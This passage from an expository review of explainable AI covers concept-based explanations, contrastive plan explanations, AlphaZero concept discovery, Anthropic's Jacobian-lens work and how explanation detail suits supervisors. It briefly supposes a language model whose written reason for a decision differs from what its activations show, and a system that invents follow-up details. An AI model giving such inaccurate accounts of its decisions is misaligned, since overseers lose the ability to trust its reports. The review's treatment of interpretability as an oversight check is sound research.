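One remedy is to allow only yes or no for each concept, which leaves little room for other information. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) compares this with a penalty during training that limits how much information the concept values carry. The yes-or-no models started with much lower accuracy and improved slowly when only a few concepts were corrected, though they did well once most were. The models with the penalty improved steadily with each group of corrected concepts. That suits a supervisor better, since someone in a hurry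 will correct one or two concepts at most.

### Answering in the user's own terms

Neither method explains why the system did not follow a different plan that the supervisor proposes. *Bridging the Gap* (Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues, 2020) describes a way to do this without knowing how the planner works. The method needs only a runnable model of the task, such as a simulator, that shows what an action does in a given state and the cost assigned to it. The user supplies the vocabulary as a list of concepts, and a classifier learns to recognise each one from examples.

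Their main example is the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the agent plans to jump over a skull to reach a key. The user asks why it doesn't simply walk left. The system tries this foil in its model, finds that the action fails, and looks for a missing precondition, which is a condition the action needs in order to work:

1. It lists the concepts that are absent from the state in which the action failed. Each is a candidate.
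2. It collects other states by taking random walks from the states in the plan and the foil.
3. Whenever the action works in one of these states, it crosses out the candidates that are absent there, since the action evidently doesn't need them.
4. It reports a candidate that remains. If none remains, it reports that the list of concepts is incomplete.

Here, the explanation is that walking left failed because the condition "no skull on the left" was false. The last step is especially useful to a supervisor because the program can report that it lacks the right concept and prompt for more, whereas a program with a fixed vocabulary is likely to give the nearest explanation its vocabulary allows.

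If the foil would work but cost more than the plan, the system explains the cost instead. For an action $a$ and a set of concepts, it estimates the lowest cost of the action in any state where those concepts hold:

$$C^{abs}(\{c_1, \dots, c_k\}, a) = \min\{C(s, a) : c_1, \dots, c_k \text{ hold in state } s\}$$

The system can then tell the user that attacking the skull costs at least 500 when the skull is on the left, while the whole plan costs 20. It first looks for an explanation that uses one concept per action and adds more concepts only if necessary.

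Because these conclusions come from samples, the system also calculates how confident it is in them. Let $q$ be the probability it gives to a concept being a precondition before it sees any evidence, and $p$ the share of all sampled states in which the concept holds. If the action works in a state where the concept holds, and the classifier makes no mistakes, the probability becomes

$$\frac{q}{q + p(1 - q)}$$

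With $q$ at 0.5, one such observation raises the probability for a concept that holds in 20 per cent of states to 0.83. For a concept that holds in 95 per cent of states, one observation raises it only to 0.51, and ten only to 0.63, because the concept would usually have been present anyway. The full method also allows for classifier errors.

The search found the right precondition for all four foils in *Montezuma's Revenge*, but its confidence was only about 0.5 for three of them because the relevant conditions held almost everywhere. A supervisor who saw that figure might reject a correct explanation. Students supplied the concepts for two versions of *Sokoban*, a puzzle game about pushing boxes, and there the confidence for costs was above 0.99.

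Sreedharan and colleagues then tested the explanations on other students. For explanations of why an action failed, 19 out of 20 preferred one that gave the missing precondition to one that only identified the failed action. For explanations of why a plan cost more, students chose between a conceptual explanation and a data-level one, which listed the exact cost of each step. In the main results, 16 out of 20 preferred the conceptual explanation, but the appendix gives the number as 14, which would not be statistically significant.

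In another test, students had to solve a *Sokoban* puzzle where they could push the box only after turning on a switch. After a mistake, 23 of them saw the missing precondition and 25 saw an image that highlighted the areas an AI player would focus on. The first group took 44 seconds on average and the second took 134. The conceptual explanation stated the rule, while the image highlighted areas that included the switch but didn't show that it had to be on. The first group's advantage is therefore unsurprising, but it shows how little a supervisor can learn from knowing only which part of an image matters.

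The method explains why the plan is better than the foil according to the agent's model of the task. It doesn't explain how the agent found the plan, so its explanations are reconstructive, like those of Wick and Thompson, although they draw on the agent's own model. The stated confidence doesn't describe how the agent found the plan either. It is the probability that moving left requires the absence of a skull, and it could be the same even if the planner had never considered moving left.

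### Chess concepts without names

Users can supply a vocabulary only for things they already understand. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for concepts that people might not have. They studied AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and plays better than any human. AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations, so each decision leaves a record of the line of play it chose and those it rejected.

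Schut and colleagues assumed that a concept made AlphaZero prefer the chosen line, and that this concept corresponds to a direction in the network's activations. Let $z_t^+$ be the activations after $t$ moves of the chosen line and $z_t^-$ those after $t$ moves of a rejected one. They looked for the simplest vector $v$ that scores the chosen line at least as high at every step:

$$\min \|v\|_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^+ \geq v \cdot z_t^- \quad \text{for all } t \leq T$$

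Here $\|v\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the vector's entries, and keeping it small forces most of them to zero. If AlphaZero chose the line because that line avoided something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed.

This produced many vectors, most of which were not useful for teaching. To find difficult ideas, the researchers used only positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. They then trained an earlier, weaker version on positions that illustrated each concept and tested it on new ones. This test removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts. Finally, they kept a concept only if they could reconstruct its vector more accurately from positions in AlphaZero's games than from positions in human games, which removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts.

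Four of the world's leading grandmasters then tried to learn the remaining concepts. Each attempted four puzzles per concept for three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's calculations for the same puzzles, and then attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
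| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

These percentages correspond to 13 correct answers out of 52 before and 24 out of 52 after. All four players improved, though the fourth solved only one more puzzle than before. The study had no control group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's calculations, and the researchers acknowledge that the puzzles may have varied in difficulty. Players sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another, so the scores may understate what they learned.

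In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop to a square where a pawn can chase it away, then retreats it to the square the grandmaster would have chosen immediately. This appears to waste a move, but the pawn's advance weakens the defence of Black's king. In one continuation, White can then give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position. Players already knew about provoking a pawn to advance, but the researchers thought it was new to combine this with a long-term queen sacrifice, which goes against what players learn about the value of the pieces.

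Nobody named this concept, but Schut and colleagues found that it was related to familiar ones, including control of space. "White wants more space" would be an accessible and partly true explanation, but it would omit the reason for the bishop's detour. When a supervisor has no words for a machine's strategy, an explanation in familiar concepts may have to leave out what makes the strategy work. The grandmasters learned the concept from sequences of moves, which are close to the terms AlphaZero works in. They could do this because they read chess notation fluently and had time to study. A nurse on a ward can't read a robot's activations fluently and doesn't have time to study them.

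### Testing whether the model uses a concept

A classifier may accurately detect "crowded" in a network's activations even if the network doesn't use that information. Suppose the hospital's corridors fill up during visiting hours, when the staff also turn on the main lights. The network might avoid any brightly lit corridor, whether or not it is crowded. Its activations would still differ between crowded and empty corridors, and an explanation that mentioned crowds would sound plausible and usually fit the facts. Koh and colleagues make the same point about networks without a bottleneck. Finding that such a network encodes a narrow joint space does not alone show that the narrow space affects the diagnosis.

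A better test is to change the concept inside the network and see whether the output changes. Schut and colleagues did this by mixing some of a concept's vector $v$ into the activations $z$ that AlphaZero produced for a position:

$$\tilde{z} = (1 - \alpha) z + \alpha \beta \frac{\|z\|}{\|v\|} v$$

The numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$ control the size of the change. The researchers used chess puzzles already sorted by people into strategic themes, with 100 positions for each theme. Adding a theme's vector could make AlphaZero choose the solution more often, and the improvement was greatest for the vectors that detected their theme most reliably. This is good evidence that AlphaZero uses those themes. The researchers did not run this test on the new concepts that the grandmasters studied, so it provides no direct evidence about them.

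Measuring sensitivity to a concept activation vector is a version of the same test in which the change is very small. Overlap between concepts weakens both versions. Kim and colleagues note that the vectors for related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, often point in similar directions. If "crowded" and "brightly lit" overlap in the hospital's network, a change meant for one will also alter the other. An analyst can reduce this problem by training the classifier to separate crowded corridors from brightly lit ones, instead of from random pictures. The resulting vector represents the difference between the two.

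Researchers can also test a method on networks whose behaviour they already know. Kim and colleagues trained four networks on pictures of zebras, taxis and cucumbers with a word printed on each. In one training set the word was always right, and in the others they replaced some of the words at random. They then removed the words, and if a network still recognised the pictures, it had been relying on the image. The CAV scores closely matched these results, including for taxis, where all four networks relied more on the image.

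Fifty online workers looked at maps of the most important pixels for two of the same networks. They correctly identified whether the image or the word mattered more only 52 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50, and they were very confident in their wrong answers about as often as in their right ones. The experiment is evidence against relying on pixel maps, which are a data-level explanation, but Kim and colleagues didn't show anyone CAV scores, so it doesn't show that people would have understood the scores better.

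A supervisor without access to the network can run a cruder test by sending the robot past an empty corridor with the lights on and a crowded one with the lights off. This shows whether crowding or lighting changes its route, whatever the activations mean.

### Choosing the examples and the number of concepts

All these methods depend on someone's choice of examples. When Kim and colleagues made a vector from pictures of chief executives and used it to sort pictures of stripes, the top three were pinstripes, apparently because the vector had captured what executives wear. A different collection of executives might have produced a different vector, which the analyst would also have labelled "CEO".

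Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, examined this problem in methods that explain a network with a separate, labelled set of pictures. They found that different sets led to very different explanations of the same network. Pictures of shopping centres could therefore lead to a different explanation of the hospital's robot than pictures of hospitals would. The precaution is to use examples from the place where the system works, and to check whether a second set gives the same explanation.

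Ramaswamy and colleagues also found that the concepts were often harder to learn than the classes they were supposed to explain, which makes the explanations doubtful. If bedrooms are easy to learn to recognise but lamps are hard, the network is unlikely to identify a bedroom by first finding the lamp. They recommend using only concepts that are easy to learn. This makes the explanations more credible, but it may exclude the subtle concepts an expert would most like to ask about.

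The number of concepts matters too. Existing methods used hundreds or even thousands, but in studies with people, explanations became much less useful beyond a limit of at most 32 concepts. Koh and colleagues' bird model has 112, so a birdwatcher would find it hard to review all of them before accepting an answer. The limit is less of a problem for a system like Sreedharan and colleagues', which can search a long list and report only the one condition that the foil violated. Designers can let the vocabulary grow as long as each answer uses only a few concepts.

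### Reading concepts from language models

With a language model, nobody can list in advance all the concepts a supervisor might need. Researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, have tried to find them in the activations. *J-Space* (2026), a community article on the Hugging Face website, notes that their earlier *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* traced planning in poetry and hidden multi-step reasoning in Claude 3.5 Haiku. For example, a model that names the capital of the state containing Dallas may use "Texas" as an intermediate step without including it in the output. If researchers replaced the activations for Texas with those for California and the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento, that would be good evidence that the model was using that step.

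In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced another tool, the Jacobian lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives that shows how a small change in each input affects each output. According to *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (Bownds, 2026), the lens measures how a model's activations affect what it eventually writes, averaged over many contexts. This identifies the concepts the model is "poised to verbalize", which together form what the researchers call the J-space. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) locates the J-space in a band of the model's intermediate layers.

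Concept activation vectors also use derivatives, but they start from a person's examples, while the lens starts from effects on the model's output. The lens could therefore help a supervisor who would never have thought to test for a particular concept. Because it measures effects, it also avoids the main weakness of a classifier that only detects a concept. However, the lens averages over many contexts, which does not establish that a concept influenced one particular answer. To establish that, researchers still have to change the concept in that case and see whether the answer changes.

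The title of Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) refers to a theory from neuroscience that a small part of the brain's activity becomes available for report and deliberate reasoning, while the rest remains automatic. The article introduces the research with this distinction. Whether or not the distinction has anything to do with consciousness, an explanation based on the J-space would cover only concepts the model is ready to put into words. If the model also had an automatic preference for one supplier or corridor, the explanation could leave it out, even if that preference determined the decision.

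The evidence is also new and comes largely from the company that makes the model. Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* collects responses from invited experts, including Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the workspace theory. They questioned Lindsey over several rounds during the research, and the report changed partly as a result. Such scrutiny is useful, but it does not replace having other researchers repeat the experiments.

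If the lens proves reliable, engineers could use it to check a language model's written reports about itself. Suppose a model writes that it rejected a supplier because of the price, while the lens repeatedly detects the concept "test" in its activations. The supervisor would have reason to investigate, but not proof that the report was false. If the lens detects only "price", the supervisor has learned less, because the real reason may lie outside the J-space.

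## Choosing the level from the user, the question and the situation

A system that can explain itself at several levels must choose one for each answer. The right choice depends on who is asking, what they have to decide and what is happening at the time. Designers have proposed many rules for this choice, but researchers have tested few of them.

### What should move the level

The table lists the features that matter most. "Argument" means that a rule rests on reasoning and not on a study of people.

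| Feature | How the explanation should change | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the machine | Closer to the data, but still selective | Argument, though interviews support being selective |
| Knowledge of the task | Fewer steps | Interviews |
| Decision at hand | To the level of whatever the supervisor can change | Argument, with some support from interviews |
| Time pressure | Shorter and conceptual | Argument |
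| Workload | Shorter and conceptual | Argument and one small experiment |
| Surprise | Down to the fact the supervisor was missing | Argument |
| Suspected fault | The cause in plain words for people on the scene, readings for engineers | Experiments for people on the scene, argument for engineers |
| Stage of the task | Strategy during planning, brief notices during the run, every level on request afterwards | Argument |

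Someone who knows the machine can use an answer closer to the data. In *Plan Explanation Through Search in an Abstract Model Space*, Sreedharan, Madhusoodanan and colleagues imagine a Mars rover that returns to base before going to watch a sandstorm. If a mission-control operator asks why it doesn't go straight there, the rover could answer that it needs a new battery pack to observe the storm for 30 minutes without interruption. If the lead designer of its decision-making software asks, it could answer "I am carrying battery-pack #00920". This data-level answer is shorter only because the designer knows that some packs would not last and can supply the rest of the reasoning.

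Even specialists don't want all the data. In *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025), AI experts described existing explanation tools as overwhelming, and one complained of getting "30 plots slapped down" to search through. Expert workers in *From Tool to Agent* (2026) wanted compressed signals that could quickly support or challenge their judgement. But people do not always perform best with the explanations they prefer. *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026) raises the possibility that explanations disrupt experienced users' mental models, but the performance difference behind this suggestion was not statistically significant.

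The decision at hand can matter more than expertise. The workers in *From Tool to Agent* wanted different support depending on whether they were checking their own judgement, reasoning through uncertainty or learning how to decide. In the hospital, a nurse may face two different decisions within five minutes, with the same expertise for both. If she is deciding whether to wait for the robot, she needs its arrival time, which is a number. If she is deciding whether to clear visitors from a corridor, she needs to know that the crowd caused the detour.

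The advice on workload and time pressure is mostly untested. *Adaptive XAI in High Stakes Environments* (2025) proposes brief summaries when the user is busy or under stress, such as "Scanning lower level first" from a search robot. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) found that time pressure can change which form of AI assistance best balances speed and accuracy. However, those forms differed in when people saw the AI's advice, so the result doesn't show which level of explanation suits someone in a hurry.

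Surprise is a useful signal because it means the supervisor expected a different outcome (the foil) and didn't know something that ruled it out. Supplying the missing fact may be enough. If the same thing happens again, it will be less surprising, so the robot can probably explain less. Khanna, Yadollahi and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Effects of Explanation Strategies to Resolve Failures in Human-Robot Collaboration*, with 55 people who had never worked physically with a robot. Each person worked with a robot to fill a shelf over four rounds, and the robot failed with nine of the 16 objects. Its shortest explanation named the failed action ("I can't pick up the object"). Longer ones added the cause and then the last step that had succeeded.

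The robot's explanations stayed equally detailed for some groups and became less detailed from round to round for others. People's satisfaction depended on the robot's earlier explanations as well as the current one, which suggests that a short explanation can be acceptable after a longer one. Whether people resolved a failure depended on the type of failure as well as the amount of detail.

The evidence on suspected faults is better. *Explainable AI for Robot Failures* (Das, Banerjee and Chernova, 2021) reports a study in which people without technical training saw a simulated robot stop while moving objects around a kitchen. They received either no explanation, the failed action alone, or the failed action along with its cause, the previous successful action, or both. They were best at identifying the failure and a solution when they received all three pieces of information. For a hidden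 object, for instance, they learned that the robot had finished scanning but couldn't find the object because something was blocking its view. An engineer might prefer a diagnosis such as "localization mismatch with odometry" (two estimates of the robot's position disagree), but it would not help someone in a kitchen.

Das and colleagues chose failures that participants could be expected to understand, so the result may not extend to a broken circuit board. Their explanations all used everyday words, as did those in Khanna and colleagues' study. Both experiments therefore tested specificity more than level of abstraction. The results support telling people the cause of a failure, but neither experiment compared everyday words with sensor readings.

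The right level also depends on the stage of the task. Li, Chiossi and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration*, recommend giving reasons and predictions during planning and concise cues during the run, particularly when time is short. A supervisor can still change the strategy easily when approving a plan, but may have only a second to stop the robot once it is moving. At a debriefing, the supervisor has time to question any decision, so the robot should be able to explain its decisions at every level.

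These features can conflict. If the robot stops in front of an approaching hospital bed, the supervisor needs more information about the suspected fault but has little time to take it in. The best explanation in the kitchen study was only one sentence long, so the robot could give the cause and its last successful step immediately and the readings later.

### Rating concepts by complexity and importance

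In *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge*, Wallis and Shortliffe turned one of these features, expertise, into a rule that a program can follow. Their prototype, from the early 1980s, explained chains of medical causes. The person who entered the medical knowledge rated every concept separately for complexity and importance, because the same kind of detail can matter for one disease and not for another. For example, complex biochemistry is essential for understanding diseases in which the body can't store or release sugar properly, but unimportant for most hormone disorders.

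The physician typed in a level of expertise from 1 to 10. The program then chose what to mention:

1. It set a range from the physician's expertise to two points above it.
2. It kept the concepts whose complexity fell within that range, since simpler ones might be obvious and more complex ones too difficult.
3. It added any concept whose importance was at least two points above the physician's expertise.
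4. It kept both ends of the chain, whatever their ratings.
5. It closed the gaps. If it had dropped B from a chain in which A causes B and B causes C, it stated that A causes C.

If the physician typed MORE DETAIL, the top of the range rose by two points. With $e$ for expertise, $d$ for the top of the range (at first $e + 2$), $c$ for a concept's complexity and $i$ for its importance, the program mentioned an intermediate concept if

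$$e \leq c \leq d \quad \text{or} \quad i \geq e + 2$$

Wallis and Shortliffe's example is a simplified account of how overactive parathyroid glands, which regulate calcium, cause kidney stones.

| Concept, from cause to effect | Complexity | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| Overactive parathyroid glands | 3 | 8 |
| More cyclic AMP, a signalling molecule | 9 | 1 |
| More active osteoclasts, the cells that break down bone | 8 | 1 |
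| Bone breakdown | 6 | 3 |
| High calcium in the blood | 3 | 8 |
| High calcium in the urine | 7 | 4 |
| Calcium-based kidney stones | 2 | 3 |
| Kidney stones | 1 | 6 |

For a physician with expertise 3, the range is 3 to 5. The only intermediate concept that qualifies is high calcium in the blood, so the program explains that overactive glands raise the calcium in the blood, which causes kidney stones. MORE DETAIL extends the range to 7 and adds bone breakdown and calcium in the urine to the explanation.

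For a physician with expertise 6, the complexity range is 6 to 8, which covers osteoclasts, bone breakdown and calcium in the urine. High calcium in the blood now falls below that range, but it stays in the explanation because its importance, 8, is exactly two points above the physician's expertise.

The rule gives odd results for beginners. At expertise 1, an importance of 3 is enough, so the explanation includes bone breakdown and even calcium in the urine, which has a complexity of 7. A beginner would get five causal steps, while someone with expertise 3 would get two. A fixed importance threshold, such as 8 for everyone, would avoid this. At expertise 10, no intermediate concept qualifies, so the program would state only that overactive parathyroid glands cause kidney stones, which is at least consistent with what the expert workers in *From Tool to Agent* asked for.

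The causal links also had complexity ratings, because a difficult mechanism can connect two simple concepts. In such cases the program added a short prewritten text. It could explain, for instance, how a substance released when a fetus's red blood cells are destroyed reaches the fluid around the fetus.

Shortening a causal chain can hide how uncertain it is. The link from calcium in the urine to calcium-based stones had a strength of only 0.5, where 1 means certainty, but the sample explanations present every step as a cause. A physician who sees "kidney stones are caused by high blood calcium" cannot tell that the program has skipped a weak link. Keeping any weak link in the explanation, regardless of its complexity, would be safer.

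Wallis and Shortliffe do not report a trial with physicians. The ratings were also one person's judgement, and someone would have to produce them for every concept in a large system.

### Inferring the level from the foil

A supervisor's question can reveal what she knows, so a system need not always ask her to rate her own knowledge. *Using state abstractions to compute personalized contrastive explanations for AI agent behavior* (Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2021) applies this idea in a method called hierarchical expertise-level modelling. The planner's model of the task lists the relevant facts and each action's required conditions and effects. The method assumes that the user has the same model with some of the facts missing.

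In one version of the rover example, the rover can collect a rock only if its battery is more than 75 per cent full. Someone who doesn't know this might ask why the rover doesn't drive straight to the rock. An engineer might ask why it doesn't charge from its solar panels on the way. Her foil shows that she already knows about the battery, so the rover only has to explain that its solar panels aren't active.

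To represent different users, the method deletes facts from the planner's model wherever they occur. The resulting versions form a lattice, with the most detailed version at the bottom and one fewer fact at each step up. Deleting a fact can only remove conditions, so a plan that works in a detailed version also works in every coarser version above it. In the terms of the delivery example, the coarser versions are unsound, because they can promise that a plan will succeed when it won't. The search for an explanation works as follows:

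1. The designers list the facts that a user might not know.
2. The user proposes a foil.
3. The system finds the coarsest versions of the model in which the foil works.
4. It adds facts to these versions until the foil fails in all of them, looking for the set of facts that is cheapest to explain.
5. It tells the user about those facts and how they make the foil fail.

The effort of explaining a fact is measured by the number of changes the fact makes to the user's model. A condition that applies to many actions therefore takes more effort to explain than one that applies to a single action.

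Suppose the hospital robot has a low battery and a tray full of used containers. It plans to empty the tray, charge, collect the samples and deliver them. The nurse asks why it doesn't collect and deliver the samples immediately. The designers have listed three facts she may not know, with these invented costs:

| Fact | Cost | Does the foil fail once the nurse knows it? |
|---|---|---|
| The robot needs an empty tray to collect samples | 3 | Yes |
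| The robot needs a charged battery to deliver samples | 5 | Yes |
| The robot needs a pass to use the lift | 2 | No, because it has one |

Each of the three facts can be included or left out, which gives $2^3 = 8$ possible versions of the model. The nurse's foil works only in the two versions that include neither the tray nor the battery. She must have one of these in mind, but the robot doesn't know whether she knows about the lift pass. It starts with the coarser version, which contains none of the three facts. Adding the tray is the easiest way to make the foil fail, so the robot explains that its tray must be empty before it can collect the samples.

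More generally, let $P$ be the facts the user may lack, $F$ the set of foils and $M_H$ the user's model. If $C(E)$ is the cost of explaining a set of facts $E$, the system looks for

$$E^{*} = \arg\min_{E \subseteq P} C(E) \quad \text{such that every foil in } F \text{ fails in } M_H + E$$

The system doesn't know the user's model, $M_H$, but Sreedharan and colleagues show that the least demanding explanation for the coarsest possible versions of that model is also the least demanding for the actual one. In the example, the tray is the right answer whether or not the nurse knows about the lift pass.

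Finding the set of facts with the lowest total weight can take a very long time when there are many facts and foils. A quicker method repeatedly picks the fact with the lowest weight per foil it resolves. Suppose the nurse also asks why the robot doesn't empty its tray and then deliver the samples without charging. The tray has a weight of 3 and resolves only her first foil. The battery has a weight of 5 and resolves both, which is 2.5 per foil, so the robot mentions only the battery.

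The smallest explanation can leave out something a supervisor needs. After the first answer, the nurse might empty the tray herself and then see the robot leave to charge anyway. One obstacle is enough to show that her plan fails, but she has to remove all of them to make it work. If she asks what it would take for the robot to leave immediately, it should mention both the tray and the battery.

Sreedharan and colleagues tested the search on 30 problems from each of five standard planning tasks. With one foil, an explanation always needed a single fact. In the rover task, it required an average of 3.6 changes to the user's model, compared with about 169 for explaining everything the user might not know. Across the five tasks, the smallest explanation needed 2 to 35 per cent of the changes required to explain everything.

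With four foils in the rover task, an exhaustive search took 204 seconds on average. A quicker method took 49 seconds, and its explanations scored about 5 per cent higher on the cost measure. A 49-second wait is acceptable at a debriefing but too long for someone standing in a corridor. The tests used foils generated from versions of the model in the lattice, so none came from people who were mistaken about the task.

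They then gave 28 students a *Sokoban* puzzle without telling them what each action required. After an invalid move, 14 students saw the full details of the model. The other 14 saw only the part about a condition they had violated, plus the parts for any earlier mistakes. The second group finished in 164 seconds on average, against 201 for the first, and reported a lower workload (8.4 against 10.1, from ratings on a 20-point scale). The paper gives no significance tests. The researchers also chose the condition directly from the failed move instead of using the search, so the study supports leaving out irrelevant detail but doesn't show that the method can identify what a real user knows.

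Abstraction in this method is often closer to low specificity, because it leaves out facts without changing the words for the rest. Designers can make the method choose between vocabularies by arranging the lattice so that the search tries easier concepts first. In Sreedharan and colleagues' example, a robot putting away groceries would first look for an explanation in the rules of the task, such as keeping medicines in the medicine cabinet. It would turn to the positions its arm can reach only if that failed. Someone has to decide in advance which concepts are easy, much as someone had to rate complexity for the Stanford prototype.

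### Operational, tactical and strategic messages

A supervisor also needs the system to tell her what it is about to do, often before she asks. Li and colleagues propose a framework for such messages with three dimensions: how much of its reasoning an agent reveals, which level of the task it communicates about, and whether it uses sight, sound or touch. The task levels are operational, for immediate actions; tactical, for short-term plans; and strategic, for long-term goals and the reasoning that guides the whole task.

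These levels, like those in Rasmussen's hierarchy, are separate from the choice of vocabulary. The hospital robot could use conceptual or data-level terms at any level.

| Level | Conceptual message | Data-level message |
|---|---|---|
| Operational | I'm stopping for the bed. | Obstacle at 0.8 m, braking to 0 m/s |
| Tactical | I'll take corridor B to the laboratory. | Corridor B, 63 m, predicted 70 s |
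| Strategic | Arriving on time matters more than taking a short route. | Minimise distance, subject to time ≤ 80 s |

Li and colleagues illustrate the levels with a delivery drone that beeps as it descends, a drilling robot that vibrates a worker's wearable device when it is ready for them to move together, and a car that projects two possible routes onto the road before a trip. They advise designers to identify the levels a task requires and to avoid mixing details from different levels in one cue. Immediate actions need a signal at once, but messages about distant plans can wait until the person is less busy.

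This is sensible advice for alerts, since people may miss a warning that a robot is braking for a bed if it also announces its delivery strategy. The advice is poor for answers to why-questions, because a reason often connects an action to a higher-level goal. "I'm turning left because the other corridor would make the samples late" combines an operational detail with a strategic one, and the nurse needs both. In the earlier survey about a household robot, people rated explanations with a goal and a belief as the most useful. Designers could therefore keep unprompted notices to one level and let answers combine levels. Li and colleagues offer no experimental data, so the rule for notices also rests on argument.

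### When the system chooses badly

A single rating of expertise is often wrong for some of the subjects a supervisor asks about. An experienced nurse knows the ward but may not know the robot. If she rated her expertise as 8 in a program like Wallis and Shortliffe's, the program would omit simple facts about robots as too obvious for her. Wallis and Shortliffe considered using separate ratings for different subjects, and inferring a user's knowledge of one subject from a related one, but they concentrated on the single rating in their experiments.

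If an answer is too technical, the nurse notices immediately that she doesn't understand it, but an answer that is too simple may sound complete, so she may not realise there is more to ask. When a robot can't determine which level suits its user, it should therefore start with a conceptual answer and mention that more detail is available.

A foil can also mislead the system. If the nurse believes that the robot can climb stairs, her question comes from a false belief rather than a missing fact. Sreedharan and colleagues handle this by having the search consider every fact in the planner's model, including those the designers expected her to know. The system can still show why her plan fails, but the explanation may be much longer and repeat things she already knows.

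*Adaptive XAI in High Stakes Environments* proposes adjusting explanations to a person's state, with more detail when trust is higher. This might suit a teammate who has become comfortable with the machine, but a supervisor with little trust in the robot has the strongest reason to check its data. A simpler explanation would leave out the information that could confirm or remove her doubts.

A robot may also keep a record of what it has explained and shorten later explanations on the assumption that the user remembers. In *Personalised Explanations in Long-term Human-Robot Interactions* (2025), a language model shortens a kitchen robot's explanations according to what the user probably knows about the robot. If the robot explained something relevant more than several weeks ago, it mentions when. The evaluation used synthetic data, so it doesn't show whether people would remember the earlier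 explanation. On a hospital ward, shifts change, so the current supervisor may not have heard it.

Finally, when the robot changes the level of its explanations, the nurse may think it has changed how it makes decisions. Suppose it tells her on Monday that corridor A was crowded and on Tuesday that the predicted time was 90 seconds. She could reasonably conclude that it has stopped taking crowds into account, even if it made both decisions in the same way. This risk is plausible, though the studies described here don't measure it. A simple precaution is to keep the conceptual reason in both answers and add the number to the second.

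### Who should control the level

If the supervisor sets the level, she knows what kind of answer to expect. The route narrator in *Verbalization* worked this way in its basic form. But people may not bother to change the settings. Physicians using MYCIN could add a number to WHY to get a summary of several rules at once, but they seldom did, according to Wallis and Shortliffe.

If the system sets the level, the supervisor doesn't have to do anything. Hierarchical expertise-level modelling comes close to this, since she only has to state her foil. The system can respond to things she can't see, such as a narrow margin, but it can also misjudge her and change the form of its answers without her knowing why.

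Wallis and Shortliffe's prototype used mixed control. The physician set the expertise level, the program selected what to include, and the physician could ask for more. In the hospital, the robot could choose a starting level from the person's role and question, then keep to any level they select. It could add a warning when a decision was close or a sensor seemed faulty, but it should remove detail only if asked. An engineer who had selected sensor readings would still get them during a busy hour, and the nurse would learn that a decision was close without changing a setting. This arrangement avoids several of the failures above, but none of the studies described here compares it with the other two on the same task.

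## Moving between levels within one dialogue

A supervisor who has heard one explanation often asks a question that depends on it. The nurse learns that corridor A was crowded and asks, "How do you know?" She has mentioned neither the corridor nor the crowd, so a robot that interprets each question separately can't answer her.

Along with a trace of the delivery, the robot needs a record of the conversation, including what it has already told its supervisor, so that it can work out which part she is asking about. Each claim also needs a link to the data behind it, as recorded when the robot made its decision. If the robot takes a new reading of corridor A when she asks, it will describe the corridor as it is now, which may differ from how it was when the robot turned away.

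Follow-up questions can also protect the supervisor from misleading omissions. A short explanation of a complicated system always leaves something out, and she can't tell from the explanation whether the missing part matters. Weld and Bansal, in *Intelligible Artificial Intelligence*, argue that people should therefore be able to ask for more detail until they are satisfied. This works only if the more detailed answers come from a record of the decision. If the program that wrote the first explanation also invents the details, further questions will show her only that its story is consistent.

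### Storing the plan behind an explanation

In MYCIN, each further WHY moved one goal up the history tree, regardless of what the physician wanted to know. In the late 1980s, Johanna Moore and William Swartout, who had earlier built XPLAIN, designed an explanation program that interpreted a follow-up question in light of what it had just told the user. It worked with an expert system that recommended improvements to LISP programs.

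The explanation program made a plan before producing any text. The top of the plan was the effect the explanation should have, such as persuading the user to make a change. The steps towards that effect came below it, such as stating the purpose of the change or contrasting two commands, and the sentences were at the bottom. The program kept the finished plan, including the other methods it could have used and anything it had assumed the user already knew.

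In one example, the expert system recommends replacing a LISP command with a more general one, and the user asks why. The system explains that the change is meant to make the user's code easier to maintain, and contrasts the two commands using a technical term. The user asks what the term means, and the system defines it with examples. Users could also type "Huh?" if they were lost and couldn't say where. The system then looked in its plan for a step that might have failed and tried another method, such as giving an example instead of a definition.

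The same idea would help the hospital robot answer a bare "Why?" after it reports that corridor A was crowded. The nurse might be asking why the crowd mattered, why people had gathered or why the robot believed there was a crowd. If the stored plan shows that the robot has already told her about the deadline, she probably doesn't need to hear why the crowd mattered. The robot has no information about why people gathered, so its evidence for the crowd is the most useful thing to report.

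A plan of this kind records why a sentence is in the explanation, but not why the robot chose corridor B. To answer the nurse, the robot has to use the plan to find the claim she means and the trace to find the data behind it.

### Learning what "tell me more" means

The route narrator in *Verbalization* had separate settings for abstraction, specificity and locality, but a person is unlikely to use those terms when asking for a different narration. "Tell me more" could mean that the person wants more steps, distances, or a part of the route that the robot left out.

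In *Dynamic Generation and Refinement of Robot Verbalization*, Perera, Selvaraj and colleagues (2016) studied how people ask a robot for different narrations of its route. They used these requests to train a model that maps what a person says to the narration settings. The robot can then change its narration during a conversation, without anyone having to list in advance every phrase that might mean "in more detail".

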